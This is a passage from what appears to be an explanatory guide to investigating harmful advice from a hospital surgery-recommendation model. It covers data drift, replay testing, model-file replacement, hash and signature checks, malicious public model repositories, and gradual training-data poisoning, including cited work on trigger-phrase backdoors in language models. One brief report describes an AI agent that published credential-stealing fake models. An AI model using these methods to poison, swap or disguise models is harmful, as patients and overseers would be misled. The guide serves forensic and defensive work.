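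The choice of accuracy measure can also hide a problem. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed, over six simulated years, a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who needed admission above a random patient who didn't, rose slightly, from 0.860 in training to an average of 0.875 in the simulation. But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Similarly, a vendor who checked only the AUROC of a surgery model would find nothing wrong if the model ranked its patients correctly but gave all of them probabilities that were too high, which would push many across the cut-off for surgery.

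A practical compromise is to have experts review a sample of cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists regularly re-read a random selection of the X-rays that AI reports as normal without a doctor. The hospital could take 50 random cases from before week 5 and 50 from after it, and have a panel of surgeons choose a treatment for each. If the panel disagreed with the model in 5 of the earlier cases and 14 of the later ones, the difference would be about 2.4 times its standard error. That would be reasonable evidence that errors had increased, though much weaker than the evidence that the surgery rate changed.

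The panel must not see the model's advice or the date of the case. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked four X-ray readers at each of two British hospital trusts to accept or reject an AI's findings over ten sessions. At one trust, the team's fitted model estimated that acceptance rose from about 70% to a little over 80%. The team could not tell whether the readers there had learned to trust the AI appropriately or had stopped checking it properly. The hospital's surgeons may also have stopped checking properly and accepted bad recommendations without complaint, so their acceptance doesn't show that the advice was good.

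### Whether the patients changed

A model can perform worse without changing, because the world around it has changed. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines dataset shift as a difference between the training data and later data in the joint distribution of the model's inputs x and the correct outputs y. Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), either factor can change. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because the hospital starts to receive patients with larger tumours. In concept drift, the right answer for a given patient changes, perhaps because a new drug makes waiting safer.

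Concept drift alone can't explain the jump from 30% to 48%. A fixed model's recommendations depend only on the features it receives, so a new drug would make more of its advice wrong without changing how often it recommends surgery. If the system didn't change, the features it receives must have changed.

The investigator can estimate how much of the jump comes from a change in the patients. Suppose the model used to recommend surgery for 20% of patients with small tumours and 60% of those with large ones, and a quarter of patients had large tumours. The overall rate was 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. If 35% of this month's patients have large tumours, the same model should recommend surgery for 34%, or 68 of 200. The change in patients therefore accounts for 8 of the 36 extra recommendations, leaving 28 that need another explanation. Tumour size would explain all 36 only if 70% of the patients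 had large tumours.

Real shifts can be less obvious than a change in tumour size. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order lactate tests when they suspect sepsis, so the model learns to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing more patients routinely, the model becomes less accurate even though patients are no sicker than before.

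Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for shifts of this kind without waiting for outcomes. Using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, they trained a model on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. To detect a shift, they tested whether a model's outputs for earlier and later patients came from the same distribution. To find when a shift happened, they repeated the test each day on patients from the latest 14 days.

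At one hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered BNP and D-dimer blood tests caused data shifts, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. It also found no shift from the COVID-19 pandemic when the team pooled the whole period, but using a 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Someone investigating harmful surgery recommendations could similarly miss a problem that lasted two weeks if they compared only whole years.

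Luis and colleagues used a cumulative-sum chart that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. It predicts from these how likely the AI is to report a finding, then accumulates evidence that the odds have doubled or halved. For the surgery model, doubled odds would mean a rise from 30% to 46%, close to what the hospital saw. The team applied the chart to two commercial X-ray products and got four alarms, although neither vendor had updated its product during the study. The likely causes are patient differences other than age and sex, or chance, since the team ran many charts without correcting for the number. Some of the team work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The results also come from only one of the two trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the other trust's data expired before anyone extracted it.

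An alarm about shifting data is weak evidence that a model got worse. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) used the start of the pandemic in Massachusetts as a known date of change and found that high drift scores were a sensitive but not a specific sign of altered performance. Accuracy on some imaging findings improved. Monitors can also miss a real decline. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without outcome data gave a reliable signal.

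If the average tumour size in the model's features suddenly rises, the patients may have changed, or the feature pipeline may have started to misread the records. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises teams to find and fix such errors before they consider retraining. The investigator should check the raw records as well as the features. If the scans show the same tumour sizes as last year, the pipeline is the more likely cause.

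### Models that spoil their own data

A successful model can also change the data that its next version learns from. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that a model learns links between patients' data and their outcomes, and that doctors alter those links when they act on its predictions. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, and doctors treat her early and save her, her record will pair dangerous test results with survival. A new version trained on many such records may learn that those results are harmless.

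In the simulation, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly does not flag. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* adds that the team held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model predicts, at 90%. One model can also degrade another. A death model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, and two models in use at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These losses were simulated, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in real hospitals.

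The loop could be tighter for the surgery model. If the hospital retrains it on the treatments that doctors chose, and the doctors often followed the model, then the training data includes the model's own advice, labeled as correct. A pipeline error in March might send 50 extra patients to surgery, and a retraining in June would then use those 50 operations as examples of good decisions. Repairing the pipeline in July would not remove what the model had learned. The investigator therefore needs the date of every retraining and, if the hospital kept one, a record of which patients' care the model influenced. Vaid recommended that health systems start tracking those patients promptly.

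### Falsified inputs

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, gave the best-known demonstration of tampering with a medical system's inputs. They built software that adds signs of lung cancer to a CT scan or removes them. The software uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The altered scans deceived three expert radiologists and an AI system for detecting lung cancer. In a covert security test, the team also intercepted and altered scans inside a working hospital network.

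*Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports that, even after the radiologists learned about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2019, so it would be unwise to rely on experts to spot tampering by eye today.

A surgery classifier that reads numbers is easier to attack. An attacker who can edit the database might only need to change a tumour's size from 9 mm to 29 mm. The model file, the library and the pipeline would pass inspection, and the stored record would match the model's advice. To find the change, the investigator needs a copy from earlier in the chain, such as the scan still on the scanner, the laboratory machine's result or a letter to the family doctor. If the attacker altered the data in transit, as Mirsky and colleagues did,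 the hospital's archive may contain only the false version.

### The replay test

The most direct way to distinguish a change in the system from a change in its patients is a replay test, in which the investigator runs the same stored cases through the old and current versions. Because the cases are identical, any difference in the advice must come from the system. Software engineers look for faults in ordinary programs in much the same way.

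1. Rebuild both versions on isolated machines from the preserved model files, libraries and pipeline code. The old version should be the one in use just before the change, here in week 4.
2. Check that each rebuilt version reproduces the advice in its own logs before going on.
3. Select 500 raw cases from before and after the change, including the patients who came to harm. "Raw" means the hospital's records as they were before the feature pipeline processed them.
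4. Run all 500 through both versions and compare the results patient by patient.
5. Restore one old component in the current version and run the cases again. Then put the new component back and move on to the next.

Raw cases are important because stored features have already been through a pipeline. If the investigator feeds the same stored features to both versions of the system, neither pipeline runs, and a pipeline fault will not show up. The stored features are still useful as a check, since the old pipeline should recreate them exactly from the raw records.

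Some hospital systems already save much of what a replay requires. PACS-AI, the imaging platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), logs the inputs, outputs, time, model version and clinician interaction for every prediction.

For the invented hospital, the results might look like this:

| Version | Surgery recommendations in 500 cases | Difference from current version |
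|---|---|---|
| Old system | 150 | −90 |
| Current system | 240 | none |
| Current system with old model file | 238 | −2 |
| Current system with old library | 236 | −4 |
| Current system with old feature pipeline | 152 | −88 |

The old system recommends surgery for 150 of the cases (30%) and the current one for 240 (48%), the same rates as in the hospital's monthly figures. Both systems were given the same cases, so a change in the patients can't explain the 90 extra recommendations. Restoring the old feature pipeline removes 88 of them, while restoring either of the other components makes almost no difference. The investigator therefore has good reason to examine the pipeline change first, although the test doesn't show whether somebody made it by mistake or on purpose. The test also doesn't show that the old system's recommendations were right and the current system's wrong, which the expert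 panel still has to judge.

These totals are net figures too, so the investigator should also check which patients' recommendations changed. The version with the old pipeline might match the old system on 148 surgery patients and add four new ones. Those four may have been close to the cut-off, where small numerical differences between software versions can change the advice.

If the old and current versions give the same harmful advice, the inputs may be wrong. A falsified tumour size, for example, would be part of the stored case, so it would affect the advice from both versions. Another possibility is that the model was wrong all along.

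### Where the replay test can mislead

The three differences in the table add up to 94, although the full gap is 90. This can happen when components affect each other's results. A mismatch of four hardly matters, but interactions can be much larger. Suppose the old pipeline filled in missing blood results with an average, the new one leaves them blank, and the new library reads a blank as zero. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they make patients look sicker than they are. Restoring either old component would then bring the count back to about 150, so each change would appear to have caused all 90 extra recommendations.

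The opposite case, in which two changes can each cause the whole problem alone, is more dangerous. Reverting either one leaves the other in place, so the count stays at 240, and an investigator who tests only one component at a time would wrongly rule out both.

The remedy is to test combinations of old and new components. Three components with two versions each give eight combinations, or 4,000 predictions, which a small classifier can produce quickly. Ten components give 1,024 combinations, so it may be more practical for the investigator to restore old components in the current system, then add new components to the old one. If the new pipeline alone raises the old system's count from 150 to about 240, there is much stronger evidence that the pipeline caused the change. Some combinations won't run, for instance because the old model file requires a feature that the new pipeline no longer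 produces.

If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, any difference between versions is real for those 500 cases and needs no significance test. But some systems vary from run to run, for example because they fill in missing values at random. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other reasons an AI system may be hard to reproduce, including hidden routing between models and updates by the provider. The investigator should run each version perhaps 20 times. If the current system's count ranges from 235 to 245, she can't conclude anything about the model file or the library from the 238 and 236 in the table, but the 152 is still far outside the range.

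A replay can also miss a backdoor because it tests only the patients in the sample. If a trigger occurs in one patient in 1,000, the chance that 500 random cases contain none is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The investigator would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the attacker chose a pattern that never occurs in ordinary records, no number of ordinary cases will reveal it. The harmed patients' cases are the most likely to contain the trigger, provided the hospital stored them exactly as the model received them. Even if the sample includes the trigger, the comparison will show no difference if the old version already had the backdoor.

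## Was the model file replaced?

In the replay test at the invented hospital, restoring the old model file made almost no difference. If it had removed most of the 90 extra surgery recommendations, the investigator would have needed to find out how the new file reached the server, whether anyone had approved it, and whether the person who installed it meant harm.

### The traces of a replacement

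To replace the model file on a simple server, somebody copies a new file to the machine, puts it at the path the service reads (the folder and filename in its settings), and restarts the service so that it loads the new file.

The example Edwards and colleagues give, a `wget` or `git clone` command, belongs to the first step. A `wget` line normally includes the source address. A `git clone` also creates a folder that usually holds the project's change history and the address it came from. If somebody has deleted the commands, network flow records may still help, because they list which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged. If the new model file is 48 megabytes, an unfamiliar address that sent the server 48 megabytes at 02:10 is worth checking. A 250-kilobyte file would be hard to spot among ordinary traffic, and a file copied from a USB stick would leave no network trace.

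The second step in Edwards and colleagues' investigation is to check when the file was last modified. This date can be misleading because `wget` usually copies it from the remote server, so a file downloaded in March may be dated the previous November. Linux also keeps a change time, which it updates whenever a file's contents or permissions change. Ordinary commands can't set the change time to a chosen value, although an administrator could get around this by changing the machine's clock.

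An approved update should also leave an entry in the model registry (a database of model versions and their status) and a record in the deployment tool showing the time and the account used. If the file in use has neither, it was probably installed outside the approved process.

The third step appears in the system log as a restart. Most services read the model into memory when they start and don't read the file again. If somebody replaced the file on a Tuesday and the service restarted on Sunday, the advice changed on Sunday, so Sunday is the date to compare with the window from the cumulative-sum chart. An intruder could also put the original file back while the service still has the replacement in memory, which is one reason to capture the memory early.

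Larger systems may download the model each time they start. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes one such system, KServe, which runs models across many machines. Each copy of the service usually downloads the model from a storage address. The contents at that address can change, and nothing checks the download. An attacker could therefore replace the model in storage without touching the hospital's servers, and the service would download the replacement at its next routine restart. The best evidence would then be the storage provider's access log and version history.

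This arrangement can also make the change hard to date. If the hospital runs six copies of the service, those that started before the replacement keep giving the old advice until they restart, so the surgery rate may climb gradually. Kliukovkin also notes that restarting only the main program reuses the file already downloaded, so not every restart in the log could have brought in a new model.

### Comparing hashes

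The main test is to compute the hash of the deployed file and compare it with the hash of the approved release. If they don't match, the investigator has to find out what differs.

The approved hash must come from somewhere an intruder couldn't reach, such as the offline database that Edwards and colleagues recommend or the vendor's own records. A hash stored in the same folder as the model is little use, because whoever replaced the model could have replaced the hash too.

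A hospital could check the model file's hash every time the system starts, because hashing is fast. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a language model with over 1.6 billion weights takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. A small surgery classifier would take well under a second.

A mismatch can be harmless, because saving or converting a model changes its bytes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied this in quantized language models, which store each weight with fewer bits to make the file smaller. They could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories (public folders of model files) in a common format. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings. An outsider would need that information to confirm that the file came from the original weights.

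In four of those repositories, the published information alone was not enough to reproduce any file of the most common compressed type. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, they rebuilt seven of eight target files exactly on a standard type of processor. The mismatches had come from build settings, not tampering. A hospital that converts its model should therefore keep the conversion script, settings and software versions so that an investigator can repeat the conversion. It also needs a new approved hash for the converted file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly states that each transformation of a model requires a new signature.

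A match with the approved release can also mislead, because that release may already have been harmful. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that better conversion records wouldn't help, because a faithful conversion of harmful weights reproduces the harmful model.

The hash may also cover too few files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, and leaving templates and other accompanying files unprotected. Suppose the surgery model outputs a category number, and a settings file translates 0 into observation, 1 into radiosurgery and 2 into microsurgery. If somebody swaps the labels for 0 and 2, the system recommends microsurgery for every patient the model would leave under observation, and the hash of the model file still matches. The investigator should therefore compare every file in the release.

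### Comparing the weights

When the hashes differ, the investigator can load both models and compare their weights layer by layer. A simple measure is the relative difference:

d = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

W_old and W_new are the weights of the same layer in the two files, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a layer with three weights changes from (0.29, −0.52, 0.80) to (0.31, −0.52, 0.80), the top of the fraction is 0.02 and the bottom is about 1.00, so d is about 2%.

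The pattern across layers narrows down what happened:

| Difference between the files | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Zero in every layer | Somebody re-saved the same weights |
| Tiny in every layer | Conversion to another number format |
| Large in the last layer only | Further training with the earlier layers fixed, or a deliberate edit |
| Moderate in every layer | Further training that started from the old weights |
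| Large in every layer, or layers of different sizes | A separately trained model |

In the small PyTorch example network, the last layer holds 850 of the 62,006 weights. Somebody could change every recommendation by replacing only that layer, which would leave more than 98% of the weights untouched.

This comparison needs the old file, which may be gone. Gan and Ghodsi's system can store a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model. An investigator with only those old hashes could still see which layers had changed, though not by how much.

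The size of a difference doesn't show how harmful it is. Liu and Tsai could distinguish tampering spread evenly through a model from ordinary rounding differences only when it affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, and that threshold rose when they allowed for more build environments. Their test missed a targeted edit to the embedding, the table that turns words into numbers. They studied language models, but their results are a good reason not to dismiss a small difference in a surgery model.

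A large difference can also be harmless. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but none of the model's answers. In a model made of decision trees, a few new training records can reshape many of the trees. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat weight comparison as a forensic indicator, not automatic proof of a cause. The replay with the old file is the better test of whether the new file caused the harmful advice.

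### Where an unknown model came from

If the deployed file is not the approved release, the investigator will want to know where it came from, and inspecting the file may quickly answer that. Edwards and colleagues note that most model files contain the name of the software framework as readable text near the beginning. If the approved model came from PyTorch and the deployed file contains the name TensorFlow, somebody has at least converted the model and may have replaced it.

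They also propose fingerprinting a model by sending it various inputs and analysing its outputs, which doesn't require the weights. One way is to look at shared mistakes. Suppose the approved model and the unknown one each disagree with an expert panel on 100 of 1,000 cases. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 10. If they share 70, one may derive from the other. But those 70 cases may be difficult for any model, so the investigator should also test some unrelated models to see how many mistakes they share with the approved one.

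Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention "model-DNA" fingerprints as support for claims that one model derives from another, but they give no error rates. An investigator who relies on a fingerprint in court should measure how often it wrongly links unrelated models of the same kind.

### Malicious models on public repositories

Many organisations build on models that others have published, often on Hugging Face, a public repository. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns that nothing shows whether a model on such a site matches what its developers intended to train.

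In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found a way to replace a model without breaking into anyone's server. Software usually requests a Hugging Face model by its author's name and its own name. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model under the original model's name. In the researchers' invented example, several medical products use a model that detects cavities in dental images. Its developer deletes the account, an attacker registers the account name, and the products start downloading the attacker's version.

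The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing their own code, and gained access to the environments where the platforms ran the models. After they reported this, Google began scanning for such models daily and now blocks their deployment.

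This kind of replacement would leave a hospital's program code and the model's name unchanged, but investigators might find evidence of it in the download log. After an author transfers a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name. If the redirects stop and requests for the old name start returning a file directly, somebody may have taken over the name. A hospital can protect itself by requesting one exact revision, identified by its hash, and keeping its own copy.

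Attackers also change files after publishing them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads, in GGUF, a file format for language models. In the largest campaign, the attacker uploaded models containing a hidden program, then days later altered the template that shapes their replies, keeping the same names. Anyone who checked only the template at upload would have missed the attack. The scan checked for hidden programs and poisoned templates, not harmful weights, so the low count doesn't show that harmful weights are rare.

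Download counts are a poor sign of safety. The security company HiddenLayer reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure it thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated. Attackers can also automate these attacks. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published fake models that stole login details. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the security firm JFrog found no real victims.

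These attacks stole passwords or gave someone control of a computer. They are good evidence that a malicious file can reach its users, but none was designed to make medical advice worse, so they are weak evidence that anyone would send a harmful surgery model. An attacker with a stolen password could still replace the hospital's model later. Gan and Ghodsi mention a closer parallel, in which an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's internal models. An insider can do this without using a public repository.

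### Model signing

A digital signature ties a file's hash to an identity. The producer computes a hash for each file in a release, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The recipient recomputes the hashes and uses the matching public key to check the signature. If an intruder alters a listed file, the check fails, and the intruder can't produce a valid new signature without the private key.

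OpenSSF runs a project that standardises signing for AI models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the project's tool, which checks whether a model carries a signature from the identity the user expects. In *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) proposes extending the manifest to datasets and other files. A hospital that learned a dataset had been poisoned could then look up which models had used it.

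How much time the check adds depends on when the file is hashed. Kliukovkin downloaded a 140-gigabyte file with and without hashing. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53.4%, raising the total from about 37 minutes to 57. He did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to a graphics processor and authenticated models up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. For a small surgery classifier, the time needed is hardly an obstacle.

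Some producers have started to sign their models. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has also brought the standard to Google's Kaggle. Recipients are further behind in checking those signatures. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that they still had to check signatures manually when a service downloaded its model. He has proposed building the check into KServe, but the project's community was still reviewing the proposal. A hospital could therefore receive a properly signed model and never check the signature.

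A valid signature also doesn't show that the hospital is running the right version. Last year's release still carries a valid signature, so an attacker or a careless engineer could install it and pass the check. Kliukovkin's proposal therefore has the service check that the model's name and, where available, its version match what is expected. A version check wouldn't stop an insider who is allowed to sign new releases.

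### Attested pipelines

Signing a finished model doesn't show how its producer made it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system that records the whole process, from preparing the data to deployment.

At each stage, a monitoring program hashes every dataset and model that goes in or comes out. The work runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can produce a signed statement of which software ran there. The monitoring program then signs a record that lists the inputs, outputs and software, and contains the hashes of the inputs' own records. A public or private log stores the records in a form that reveals later changes. To check a model, someone starts with the final file and follows the records back to the training data.

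For the surgery model, such records could show that the deployed file came from a particular training run on a particular dataset. If somebody replaced the file afterwards, the replacement would have no valid record. But if somebody poisoned the dataset before the first record was made, Atlas would produce valid records for a harmful model.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, on two language-processing models and found that it added less than 8% to training time. They cut verification time by up to half, compared with an unoptimised version of Atlas, by storing earlier results and running checks in parallel. They call the performance tests preliminary. Support for graphics processors was incomplete, which matters more for large neural networks than for a classifier that trains on an ordinary processor.

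### When the vendor runs the model

Some hospitals never hold the model file, so they have nothing to hash. They send a patient's features to the vendor's server and receive a recommendation, perhaps with a label such as "version 2.3". The vendor can change the file behind that label without telling anyone, so the model that gave the harmful advice may no longer be running when the investigator arrives.

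Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model-version attestation, which would tie each output to the model version and configuration that produced it. Each surgery recommendation could come with a signed record containing the time, the advice, and hashes of the patient's features, the model file and the settings. The hospital would store these records. After an incident, it could ask the vendor for the model file that matches the recorded hash and rerun the patient's case.

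If the vendor signs its own records, the records prove only which model the vendor claimed to have used. A trusted execution environment would make that claim harder to fake, because the hardware would sign a statement about what ran, called an attestation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU AI Act points towards attestation without defining it.

Until vendors offer this, a hospital can watch for silent changes itself by sending the same invented patients to the vendor every night and storing the answers. If the answers change, something on the vendor's side has changed. If an update alters the recommendation for 1% of patients, a set of 300 random cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the vendor returns probabilities, the hospital should store those too, because a change from 0.412 to 0.437 reveals an update even when the recommended treatment stays the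 same.

This test can't distinguish a new model from a new library or pipeline, but it gives the hospital a date, a specific question to ask the vendor, and evidence that the vendor can't later overwrite.

### A hotfix or an attack

An undocumented repair can leave almost exactly the same traces as an attack. Suppose the surgery model crashes whenever a blood result is missing. An engineer downloads a corrected file from the vendor's support server, copies it over the old one and restarts the service. The crashes stop, and the engineer tells no one. The investigator later finds a `wget` command, a changed hash, a restart and no registry entry.

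The details can help to tell them apart:

| Evidence | Suggests a hotfix | Suggests an attack | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The engineer on duty | Somebody on leave, or a new administrator account | Attackers steal passwords, and teams share accounts |
| Source host | The vendor's support server | An unfamiliar server or a personal account | An attacker may control a trusted source |
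| Approval | A repair ticket, or a message to a colleague | No request or explanation | Urgent repairs often skip approval, and insiders can obtain it |
| Concealment | A clear new filename | A false date or a disguised program | Ordinary deployment tools may preserve old dates |
| Logs | Complete, and identical to copies elsewhere | Missing only around the replacement | Routine jobs also delete logs |

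Concealment deserves particular attention because an engineer making an honest repair, even in a hurry, rarely has reason to hide it. In the fake OpenAI release, HiddenLayer found a function whose name suggested that it checked file integrity, but it fetched and ran the attackers' commands. A later stage of the attack created a scheduled task with a name like that of Microsoft's browser updater, ran it, and deleted it.

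The timing of a deletion can also suggest the motive. Somebody who erased the command history five minutes after replacing the file probably wanted to hide the replacement. If the deletion came the day after the first death, it may have been an honest engineer panicking. A copy of the logs on a separate machine can show what is missing and roughly when it disappeared.

This evidence also points less strongly to malice if staff at that hospital often make undocumented changes. The investigator can still test the engineer's explanation against the file. A repair for missing blood results should mainly change how the system handles patients who lack those results. If the new file also changes the recommendation from observation to microsurgery for patients with complete records, the explanation is incomplete. The engineer may not know why, because the vendor could have supplied a bad file. The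 next step is to hash the vendor's copy and check whether it matches the new file.

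## Was the model poisoned gradually through its training data?

An attacker who can't reach the model file may still be able to alter the records that the next version will learn from. If the vendor trained the model once and never updated it, poisoned data can't explain why it got worse, so the investigator should first check whether the weights changed between the good period and the bad one.

Engineers retrain many systems every month or quarter, adding the latest patient records to the training data and producing a new version. An online system adjusts its weights after each case or small batch, which may leave no distinct versions to compare. Hospitals can also train one model together through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. An attacker at one hospital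 can then affect the model's advice at every hospital, and the others can't inspect the records responsible.

An attacker doesn't need much access to poison a medical model. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who could do it through their ordinary work, without touching the model's code.

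### How altered records move the cut-off

Suppose a simple surgery model uses only tumour size. Training sets its cut-off halfway between the average tumour size of patients labelled "observation" (10 mm) and that of patients labelled "surgery" (30 mm), so the model recommends surgery above 20 mm. The training data contains 300 surgery records. Each month an attacker adds 10 false ones, all with 12 mm tumours.

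After the first month the surgery average is (300 × 30 + 10 × 12) / 310, or 29.4 mm, and the cut-off falls to 19.7 mm. After ten months the cut-off is about 17.8 mm. If the hospital sees eight patients a month for each millimetre of tumour size near the cut-off, the first update adds about two surgery recommendations a month, and by the tenth update there are 18 extra a month. Chance moves the monthly count by six or seven, so nobody would notice any single update. A real classifier uses many features, but false labels move its boundary in a similar way.

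Hospitals normally test a new version before they install it, but each poisoned version can pass. Suppose a new version may be at most one percentage point less accurate than the previous one. Ten updates that each lose 0.8 points would all pass, and accuracy would drop from 90% to 82%. Hospitals would catch this if they also compared every new version with one fixed early version.

The test data can also be poisoned. If engineers draw it from the same records as the training data, some of its "correct" answers are the attacker's false labels, and a poisoned model scores higher for reproducing them. A fixed set of cases that experts have labelled separately is safer, although it needs replacing as medical practice changes.

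Abtahi suggests running the current version alongside the two before it and having clinicians review the cases where the versions' outputs differ. Nobody has validated this for detecting poisoning. It also seems poorly suited to a slow attack, because the two earlier versions may be nearly as poisoned as the current one.

### Harm to everyone or to one group

Attackers may try to make a model worse in general (an indiscriminate attack) or make it fail for a particular kind of patient (a subpopulation attack). A subpopulation attack is harder to see in an overall accuracy figure.

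Suppose 4% of the hospital's patients are over 75 with small tumours, and poisoning cuts the model's accuracy for them from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only two points. In a test set of 500 cases, the standard error of overall accuracy is about 1.3 points, so the drop could be mistaken for chance variation, especially if the attacker spreads it over several updates.

An investigator should therefore calculate the results separately by age, sex, tumour grade and referring clinic. Checking 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level will produce about two false alarms even if nothing is wrong, so the investigator should confirm any suspicious result in cases that were not used to find it.

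The harmed patients may also belong to a group that already receives worse care. Abtahi warns that staff could attribute a poisoned model's failures to familiar health disparities and not investigate. Disparities often do explain poor results in such groups, which is partly why this kind of attack is hard to detect.

### How much poison it takes

The best-controlled figures on how much poisoned data an attack needs come from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained each configuration three times. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to implant this behavior, but 100 were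 not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern held for further training of an existing model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success, so adding clean data does little to weaken this kind of attack.

The number of false records needed to corrupt a surgery classifier depends on how many genuine records describe similar patients, so 250 would not always be enough. Clean text doesn't contain a trigger phrase, so it doesn't contradict what a model learns about the phrase from poisoned text. But a false record of surgery for a 12 mm tumour contradicts every genuine record of a similar patient whom doctors chose to observe. If the training data has 1,000 similar patients and 10% had surgery, an attacker would have to add 800 false surgery records to bring the share to 50%. Small groups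 are the easiest targets because they require fewer changes. With only 40 similar patients and the same surgery rate, the attacker could add 32 false records or change the labels on 16 of the genuine ones.

Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. The effects of earlier poisoning might fade in the same way if a hospital only updates its model's existing weights with new data. But if it retrains from scratch on all its accumulated records, every new version would be trained on the poisoned ones again.

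The best-known experiment in medicine is by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes how they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models. According to NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, and the standard open benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

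The percentage doesn't carry over to a table of surgical patients, since 0.001% of 10,000 records is a tenth of one record. The failure of the benchmarks is more relevant, because a hospital's acceptance test is also a benchmark and could miss harm it wasn't designed to measure. The team built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of medical facts, and in a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A surgery classifier produces no statements to check, but a hospital could still flag any recommendation that breaks a written guideline.

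Abtahi drew on 41 security studies, without running new experiments, and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Many of the tests in those studies used general images or text. For example, one row of the paper's evidence table lists the application as "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but the tests behind it used standard language datasets.

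Abtahi also invented eight attack scenarios. In the one closest to a surgery classifier, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 historical records in a system that allocates donor organs. Abtahi rates confidence in this scenario as low and its basis as "extrapolated; unvalidated". The estimates of how long attacks would go unnoticed, commonly 6 to 12 months, are also expert judgement. Together, these works make poisoning a serious possibility for a hospital, but none measured how many records it would take to poison a model that reads a table of patient features.

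### Finding the first bad version

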